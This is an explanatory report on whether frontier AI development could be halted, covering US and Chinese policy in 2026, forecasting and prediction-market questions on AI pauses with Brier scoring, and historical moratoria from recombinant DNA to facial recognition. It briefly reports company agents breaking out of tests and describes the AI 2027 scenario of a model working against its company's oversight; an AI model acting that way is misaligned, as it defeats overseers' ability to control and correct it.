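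Some members of Congress want a direct limit. In late November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote on X that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, but she did not attach a bill. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes her post, which responded to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on the danger of losing control. By early December Congress had passed no limit on training, and Amodei's proposed law was still an outline.

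Governments have interfered with products and chips under laws written long before frontier AI, so the record does not support the broad claim that they won't act. To stop training for safety reasons, however, most would need a new law or a very broad reading of an old one. An emergency could produce either, and Lutnick's letter shows how far an administration may stretch export law when it is in a hurry.

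### Governments that moved the other way

In 2025 the best-known "AI moratorium" in Washington was a plan to stop regulation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules, while opponents in both parties objected that Congress had no federal law to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump pursued the same aim in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The word "moratorium" in an old forecast can therefore refer to a halt in either AI development or AI regulation.

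The European Union has kept its AI rules but postponed some of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The postponement is a sign that the EU is less willing to regulate, but it left in place the Commission's new power over general-purpose models, which is more relevant to whether AI development could be halted.

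Trump rejected a slowdown outright in September 2026, in the weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September, the same week he vowed never to "stifle" AI, he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it contains no promise to slow or stop training.

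In June the same administration had forced the best model of one of these companies off the market. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to general rules but not to intervention itself. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Another sudden order against one model is probably more likely than an American law that halts training across the industry.

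### Talks between Washington and Beijing

One of the most common arguments against an American halt is that it would not bind Chinese developers. But officials from the two countries held a first discussion of AI during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in ifeng's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). When Trump hosted Xi Jinping later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

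ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

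On 10 November Bessent, who leads the American side, set out his aims for the talks. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He did not mention limits on training. Shared test methods would be useful for any later agreement, because two states cannot agree to stop at a danger level that they measure differently.

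Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement. The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not limit AI development.

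It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported beforehand that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were negotiating its agenda and participants. By early December, no public confirmation had emerged that they met that day. The leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, which arguably met the deadline, but a meeting of presidents that also covered trade, Taiwan and much else is not obviously a session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

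China has publicly responded to the year's calls for a slowdown by asking for coordination, without offering to slow down. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Neither appeal, as reported, included a proposal to cap or pause training.

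At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which he called "almost completely good". Trump's refusal of common rules in November, when Xi was asking for them, complicates the argument some Americans make that a halt is pointless because China would never take part. But Xi risked little by asking. China has less access to advanced chips than the United States, so it would lose less from many kinds of shared limit, and a general appeal for human control does not oblige Chinese developers to stop anything. Neither government has yet tested the other by offering to halt a particular kind of training under inspection.

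## What forecasters and prediction markets said, and how they scored

People have been estimating the chance of a halt since the spring of 2023, mostly on four websites. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. Manifold runs markets in play money, and Kalshi and Polymarket run them in real money. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of about 10%.

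By early December 2026, only a few of the questions about a halt had passed their deadlines, and the answer to those appeared to be No. Several others were still open when companies began to pause training that summer. Whether the pauses count as a Yes depends on each question's wording, which was often written years earlier.

### The early questions

In an early Metaculus question about the Future of Life Institute's letter, *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in*, about 40 people forecast whether Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Google's head, Sundar Pichai, would sign by that date. None did. The forecasters jointly earned a baseline score of 82.5. Metaculus calculates this score as 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened, and averages it over the life of the question. Someone who always answers 50% earns 0,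 and someone certain of the right answer earns 100. A steady forecast of about 89% No would have earned roughly 82.5. The crowd was right to doubt that these executives would sign, but the question doesn't count as a forecast of a halt, because signing a letter doesn't halt development.

The Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) opened on 30 September 2023, the month in which Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. For a Yes, a laboratory had to pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and on 13 January 2025 Metaculus resolved the question as No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A pause because thieves might steal the model would not have counted, and that risk was one of Anthropic's main reasons for postponing its next model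 in November 2026.

A broader Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, would resolve Yes if any of the three laboratories announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, and cited safety as the reason. Metaculus showed a probability of 5% in October 2024, from 82 forecasters, 4% around January 2025, and 0.1% by October 2025. No laboratory did so, so the question should resolve No, though no official resolution is known.

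The 4% was the median forecast. The mean was 6.7%, because some forecasters thought a pause much more likely than most did. If the answer is No, the median will have a Brier score of 0.0016 and the mean 0.0045, almost three times as high (lower is better), although both summarise the same forecasts.

Part of the fall to 0.1% was due to the approaching deadline. If the monthly chance of a pause had stayed constant, a forecast of 5% in October 2024 would have fallen to about 1% a year later, with less than three months left. The actual forecast was a tenth of that, so forecasters had also become more sceptical. Ten months after that forecast, OpenAI suspended some of its training.

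Manifold copied the question for its own users as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. The probability there was 12%, apparently in late 2024, when Metaculus users were at about 5%. By February 2025 Manifold's probability had fallen to 4%, although the number of traders had grown only from 57 to 59. Both groups were forecasting the same event from the same public information, so the seven-point gap between them gives some idea of how much error to expect in any of these figures.

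In February 2025 Manifold also had markets on three broader questions. Traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027, a 5% chance that an international pause would be in effect on 1 January 2028, and a 1% chance that government regulation would bring about a global pause by 2025. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, but no such pause existed at either point.

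### Prices in 2026

Kalshi opened a contract in December 2024 on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026), and 13% five days later, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Traders considered a safety pause unlikely two months before OpenAI announced one.

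In a January comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, one trader called the contract's question "weird" because companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns". The complaint is only half right, because the contract does not mention releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The contract was still trading in early June, so the months-long delay had evidently not settled it.

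A similar Manifold question, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, does count release delays. Its market probability was 25% in May 2026, when only three people had traded on it.

Polymarket's traders also bet on government action. In early July, days after the US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5, they put a 31% chance on it removing public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. By October they were betting on whether Anthropic would pause training itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) takes its figure from a Polymarket post of 10 October and calls such a pause "a scenario considered fringe just months ago". OpenAI's 11-day pause had ended on 1 October, but OpenAI had not yet said so.

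The table below leaves out calls for a pause. For questions that are still open or too doubtful to judge, it gives the Brier score under each possible outcome.

| What had to happen | Site | Probability and date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would "pause any of their models" before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities" | Metaculus | No dated figure | Settled No for all three | None |
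| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026 | Metaculus | 5%, October 2024; 4%, about January 2025; 0.1%, October 2025 | Events point to No; no settlement known | 0.0025; 0.0016; 0.000001 |
| The same | Manifold | 12%, about late 2024; 4%, February 2025 | Events point to No; no settlement known | 0.0144; 0.0016 |
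| A global pause on "cutting-edge AI research due to government regulation by 2025" | Manifold | 1%, February 2025 | Events point to No; no settlement known | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI would "pause capabilities R&D voluntarily before 2027" | Manifold | 16%, February 2025 | Deadline not reached; depends on whether a partial pause counts | 0.0256 if No; 0.7056 if Yes |
| An "international pause on large AI training runs" would be in effect on 1 January 2028 | Manifold | 5%, February 2025 | Deadline not reached; no such pause exists | 0.0025 if No; 0.9025 if Yes |
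| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027 | Kalshi | 10%, 3 June 2026; 13%, 8 June 2026 | Events appear to meet the text; no settlement known | 0.81; 0.7569 if Yes |
| A major technology company would "publicly pause or limit AI development due to safety concerns" before 2027 | Manifold | 25%, May 2026 | Events appear to meet the text; no settlement known | 0.5625 if Yes |
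| "US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026" | Polymarket | 31%, early July 2026 | Deadline not reached; no new removal known | 0.0961 if No; 0.4761 if Yes |
| "Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" (October 2026) | Polymarket | 40%, 10 October 2026 | Plain words point to No; no settlement known | 0.16 if No; 0.36 if Yes |

### One pause, two answers

In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Kalshi's full *AIPAUSE* contract and the Metaculus question about all large training runs would resolve differently on this pause because of their wording, even ignoring the Metaculus deadline, which had already passed.

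| Requirement | Kalshi | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Who | One of four companies, including OpenAI: met | One of three companies, including OpenAI: met |
| What stops | Development or training of any model, or any other AI research: met by the stop to RL | All training runs above a certain size: not met, because the stop applied to one kind of training |
| Why | Safety reasons: met | Safety reasons: met |
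| How long | No minimum: met | No minimum: met |
| Evidence | The companies' own releases or reporting by the New York Times: met by OpenAI's announcement | An announcement by the company: met |
| Answer | Yes | No |

No is the better answer on Metaculus's terms, though more careful wording would have prevented one decent argument for Yes. The question does not specify what size counts, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued, so there may have been some size above which nothing was training. But if that were enough, a company could satisfy the question by delaying only its largest run. OpenAI also did not announce a size limit, and it chose what to suspend by the type of training and the purpose of the model.

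OpenAI's September pause comes closer to a Yes on the Metaculus question, though the answer could have depended on how a reader understood one phrase in the company's announcement. The pause nearly met the question's wording if it covered all training of OpenAI's most capable models. If it covered only training in which models used tools, pretraining could continue and the answer is No.

The Kalshi wording has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new safeguards can pause a single training run over an unresolved alert, and that Anthropic built a similar tool. Under a literal reading, one such interruption at one company would count as a pause in training for safety reasons, though probably few people who bet on an "AI pause" had that in mind.

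The rules summary on Kalshi's website names only the New York Times as the source of verification, but the full contract also lists the companies themselves, so Kalshi could rely on OpenAI's own announcement. Longterm Wiki suggests that the contract is effectively a bet on whether the newspaper will publish a particular kind of article, which would be a fair criticism only of the summary. The contract should close early once a qualifying event has occurred, but it is not publicly known whether Kalshi decided that the August pause qualified.

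If the Kalshi event happened, someone who gave it 10% in June gets a Brier score of 0.81, about 500 times the 0.0016 scored by someone who gave the Metaculus event 4% in early 2025 (lower is better). The same person could consistently have made both forecasts. If the deadlines matched, any pause that satisfied the Metaculus question would also satisfy the Kalshi contract, so the Kalshi event should have the higher probability.

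### The contracts without a clear answer

The October bet on Anthropic is harder to judge because Polymarket's full rules are not known. On 26 October, with five days left, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) treated this as a pause in training, and a trader who bet Yes could have cited that headline.

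The filing's wording is weaker than the headline. Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches, which takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes that delay as a move from November to January. If it is the same delay, training was not due to start until after the contract expired, so Anthropic had not interrupted anything by 31 October. The plain meaning of "pauses AI training by end of month" therefore points to No, although a rule that accepted an announced delay would point to Yes.

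Earlier pauses are a simpler explanation for the 40% price than traders having heard about the delay before the filing. OpenAI had announced two pauses in two months, and Anthropic had paused some of its own RL over the summer, so traders already had reason to think that Anthropic might stop something else.

Even with full rules, someone would have to determine what Anthropic had done, and Anthropic is the only source for the dates. Tech Trenches' author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than an ordinary blog post.

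Manifold's question about major technology companies is easier. Its rules define a major company as one with a market value above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. The company has to announce a concrete step, such as halting the training of particular models or delaying a product, and give safety as the primary reason. Anthropic appears to have met every condition on 30 November, when Amodei announced the postponed training and the held-back releases. Its shares had been trading for 11 days by then, and CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* relays a Reuters estimate that the listing would value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Meta's delay of its Muse model may have qualified earlier, though it is unclear whether safety was the primary reason.

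The 16% question about OpenAI has the broadest wording. OpenAI did "pause capabilities R&D" in August if that means any substantial interruption, but not if it means stopping all work on making models more capable, since much of that work continued.

The Polymarket contract on a second removal is ambiguous about who has to remove access. In June the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. If the same thing happened again, a strict reader could say that the company, not the government, had removed public access. However, the word "another" in the question suggests that its writer thought the June episode counted.

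### Too few questions and too little money

These scores are weak evidence of who is good at forecasting halts. If every event on a list has a 10% chance, a forecaster who always says 10% beats one who always says 4% by an average of only 0.0036 per question. The typical random variation is about 0.036, ten times as large.

The accurate forecaster's average lead would reach twice the size of that random variation only after about 400 unrelated questions. After six questions, there is a 53% chance that no event has happened and the worse forecaster is ahead. The table has ten rows. One has no probability, two are about the same event, and several of the others depend on the same few pauses in 2026. Different people also answered different questions at different times, so their scores are not directly comparable.

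Comparing scores from different dates is also unfair. Metaculus users scored 0.0025 with their October 2024 forecast and 0.000001 with their October 2025 forecast, but the question had less than three months left to run when they made the later one. They deserve some credit for updating, though most of the improvement required only accounting for the shorter time left.

The real-money prices come from very small markets. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading on the Kalshi contract in the 24 hours before its June snapshot, and about $5,000 since trading began. Longterm Wiki's earlier copy, from February, shows $27,258, so the two sites presumably measure volume differently. Both totals are small compared with the $6 million that, according to CNA, had been traded by 28 October on a single Polymarket contract about the timing of Anthropic's share listing. The markets on that listing had attracted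 tens of millions of dollars in total.

In a market that small, a wrong price can last for months. A trader in June who thought the chance of a pause was 5%, rather than the 10% implied by the price, could buy the No side for 90 cents and expect to get back 95 cents on average. The expected return would be about 5.6% before fees, for tying up money for seven months with a 5% risk of losing the whole stake. Few people would bother, so prices on unlikely events tend to stay somewhat too high.

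The error in June seems to have gone the other way, and Kalshi's rules may have contributed to it. They bar employees of the four companies from trading, along with anyone else who has important nonpublic information. The ban is fair to other traders, but it keeps out the people most likely to know that a pause is coming.

Commentary on the prices can make them look more meaningful than they are. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that a 40% chance of an Anthropic pause was "far too high" to ignore, because traders had real money at risk, but it didn't say how much. Orrery's page on the 31% contract described a change of 0.0 percentage points over the past day as a slight rise, and suggested that traders "may be reading new information". Trading on that contract had totaled about $10,400 since it opened.

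### Predictions by named people

Some of the best-known sceptics in 2023 questioned whether a pause was feasible. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, wrote within days of the letter that there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up language models unless governments stepped in. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the pause implausible to implement. Their comments correctly suggested that the six-month pause would not happen, but neither man gave a probability or a date. Companies have since shown that they can stop some training on their own, though this is much less than the pause Ng and Gomez were discussing.

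Others described a pause without predicting one. In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. The organisers sketched four possible worlds in 2030 and asked what would lead to each. They published probabilities for various policies and their effects, each based on forecasts from five or six people on average. They warned that the numbers had "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information could easily change them.

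One of the four worlds, "Pause Perdures", has a lasting international pause. In the participants' story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a GPT-5-level model to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries, some of whom resign. In response, the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. China resists at first, then complies in return for access to chips.

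OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, very close to the date in the story, but the politics went differently. The alarms of 2026 came mainly from companies' own agents breaking out of tests, and the responses were company pauses and talks between states. The story also assumes that China is at least five years behind and has not yet trained a model as good as GPT-4, whereas Amodei now puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. With a lead that small, the United States would have much less to offer China than the participants imagined. These differences are not failed forecasts, because the participants were writing a plausible route to a pause.

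The same caution applies to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, when a fictional company's oversight committee learns that the company's most advanced model may be working against it. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts that model and the company returns to an older one that is easier to monitor. The team first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. OpenAI's September 2026 decision to stop using its best models internally looks a little like the slowdown ending, a year early. AI 2027 should not get a good score for that, because it also included the opposite ending.

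James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter Faster, Please favours faster technological progress, changed his mind about a slowdown on 30 July 2026, two days after laboratory employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, he wrote that fear of AI improving itself might lead to one, and he cited prediction markets as a possible hint. He said he had long been "deeply skeptical" that government would do much to delay AI because of the failure of efforts to regulate social media, the economic gains at stake, polarisation in Washington, doubts about the Trump administration's ability to manage a large governance effort, and competition with China.

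Pethokoukis's old view has so far done better on government action, since neither Trump nor Congress had limited training by early December. His new view fits the companies' behaviour better, but neither a pause nor its absence could prove him wrong, because he said only "might". If the markets that impressed him were as thinly traded as the ones above, he had little reason to change his mind because of them.

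Tech Trenches made a more pointed prediction in June 2026. Anthropic had said it would slow down only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival never would. That part of the prediction has held so far, as there has been no industry-wide slowdown. But anyone who concluded from this that Anthropic would not delay its own training was wrong within months. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the November delay no longer depends on rivals, and now objects that Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

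That September, Musk predicted that research probably would not slow, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public. Companies did later hold back finished models, but he set no date or measure for judging whether research had slowed.

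## Moratoria on other technologies

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people treat slowing a technology as a radical and unheard-of move. Her essay appeared three months before the Future of Life Institute's letter and listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethical concern, from nuclear energy to human cloning. The five halts below, two of them on her list, are well documented and differ in who stopped and who could make them stop.

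### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Some of their colleagues worried about what would happen if such bacteria escaped, and the National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice.

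In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which put animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk.

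A biologist could tell from this description whether a planned experiment was on the list, but an AI developer could not tell from "more powerful than GPT-4" whether a planned model was covered. Berg's group also asked for an international meeting early the next year to reconsider the matter. The 11 signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up their own lead, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking somebody else to stop.

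Many scientists protested the moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach was discovered. In February 1975, about 150 scientists (134 according to Time's *Doomsday*) met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict rules.

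The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. They required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments, from standard laboratory practice at the lowest level to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out at the highest. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Congress passed none of the proposed legal controls, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated the work at Harvard and MIT by ordinance in 1977.

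Within a few years researchers had found the dangers to be minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The deferral had delayed their work by months, in a field that did not yet have a product to sell. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and the NIH rules did not bind private firms. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, cites Asilomar and then warns that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It is unclear whether Berg's appeal would have worked three years later, when some of the people whose cooperation he needed had shareholders to answer to.

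### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to a history by William Burr and Hector Montford for the National Security Archive (2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Burr and Montford call this halt unilateral, but CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes it in *Working with the Adversary* (2023) as conditional on the other two countries also stopping. The Soviet Union was testing again that autumn, which fits CNA's description better.

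Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating on a test ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing for a year if the others did. All three powers hurried through more tests before talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November.

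The posts were never set up. The Soviet Union resisted inspectors on its territory, and Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The moratorium therefore had no agreed system of inspection, and after Eisenhower's pledge expired at the end of 1959, the United States was no longer formally bound. The moratorium held for another 20 months despite constant pressure from the Pentagon to resume testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

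Khrushchev, whose military was also pressing him, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later. The two countries averaged more than 100 tests a year in 1961 and 1962, compared with about 38 atmospheric tests a year by all three powers before the moratorium. The later figure includes underground tests, and the Berlin crisis would probably have led to more testing anyway. Still, critics of a short AI pause expect the same pattern of a rush before the halt and a surge after it.

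The three powers then spent two more years arguing about inspections. American negotiators first asked for 20 a year on Soviet soil and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In August 1963 they avoided the problem with a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. In the following years 108 countries signed it. France and China did not, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

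The treaty has lasted far longer than the moratorium and greatly reduced fallout, although some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). It has lasted partly because it did not stop anyone from developing weapons. Countries could still test underground, which cost more but soon became routine. An AI agreement that capped pretraining but did not limit reinforcement learning might last for the same reason.

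### Gain-of-function virus research, 2014 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, virologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, which they extended to a year. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax.

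On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask researchers with existing grants or private money to stop. The NIH identified 21 affected projects and later exempted about half of them. The pause ended after 38 months, on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing each such project before funding it.

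This halt was easy to enforce because the government only had to withhold funding, which required no inspectors or new law. It did not bind laboratories with other funding, in the United States or abroad. Which research it covered also depended on how officials interpreted the definition. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a grant that funded researchers in Wuhan to make hybrid bat coronaviruses, and critics attacked that decision after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The 2017 review system did not settle the dispute over this research, and President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

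### Heritable human genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to the resulting child's descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to create children from edited embryos before researchers had shown this to be safe and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

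Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, led by the geneticist Eric Lander and including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing in the journal *Nature* the following March. They wanted every country to promise not to permit it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice and explained its reasons. Laboratory research on embryos and editing that affects only the patient could continue.

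Countries did not adopt the proposed moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but almost all have acted as though they had. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it. Most of these rules predated the call for a moratorium. In 2019, a forecaster could have correctly predicted both that states would not agree on a moratorium and that clinics would not start editing babies. Grace considers this a notable example because countries that might gain a competitive advantage from genetic engineering have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement.

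Her example is weaker than it looks, because few people currently need embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have doctors test several embryos and choose a healthy one, which is safer than editing. The commercial incentive may be growing, as at least two American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing by 2025. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that a small team can break this kind of norm. The public did not know about his trial until a journalist found records of it, shortly before he announced the births.

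### Facial recognition for the police, 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted facial recognition within four days of each other. IBM announced that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year. Microsoft said that it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law governed it.

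Researchers and civil rights groups had been pressing for this for two years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (later a critic of the pause letter) tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

Of the five cases, these pauses are the most similar to a decision by AI companies to pause today, because the companies were commercial rivals and gave up sales. They had no known agreement to pause together. But they gave up little, because none of the three was a leading supplier of facial recognition to American police. Police departments could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia.

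The promises have formally remained in place. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, and Microsoft was still tightening its restrictions in 2024. But each company decides what its own promise covers. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, including face matching that the police could use. IBM said this did not conflict with its announcement because the system was not general-purpose. In 2024 a government list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition, and Amazon also said its ban did not cover the work.

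### The five cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Virus research | Heritable editing | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | All tests by three powers; from 1963, all except underground ones | New US funding for work that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Sales to US police; at IBM, the general-purpose product |
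| Who asked | 11 leading researchers | Anti-nuclear campaigners and the Soviet government | Worried scientists, then the White House | Summit organisers in 2015; 18 scientists and ethicists in 2019 | Researchers and civil rights groups |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody at first; the NIH from 1976 | Nobody, beyond the threat to resume | The US government, as funder | National regulators and courts | Each company, over itself |
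| Who had to comply | Every laboratory able to do the work | Three governments | 21 projects at first | Every country with capable clinics | Three sellers among many |
| What they gave up | Months of research | New weapon designs | Up to three years of funded work | A treatment that few couples need | Some sales |
| Who broke ranks | Nobody known | The Soviet Union; France never joined | Nobody known; foreign laboratories not bound | He Jiankui | Rivals never joined; two disputed contracts |
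| How long it lasted | Seven months to Asilomar, two years to the rules | 34 months; the treaty still holds | 38 months | No formal moratorium; national bans continue | Amazon's and Microsoft's limits have no end date |
| What ended it | Rules for safer work | Soviet tests during the Berlin crisis | Review of each project | Not ended | Not ended |

In two of the five cases, recombinant DNA and virus research, the researchers who stopped were waiting for rules that officials could write. The DNA researchers kept to their planned timetable, the virologists waited 38 months, and both groups resumed work under supervision. The nuclear powers were waiting for an agreement on inspections, which they did not reach. AI developers have mostly said they are waiting for better safeguards, and so far they have decided for themselves when the safeguards are good enough.

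### The selection problem

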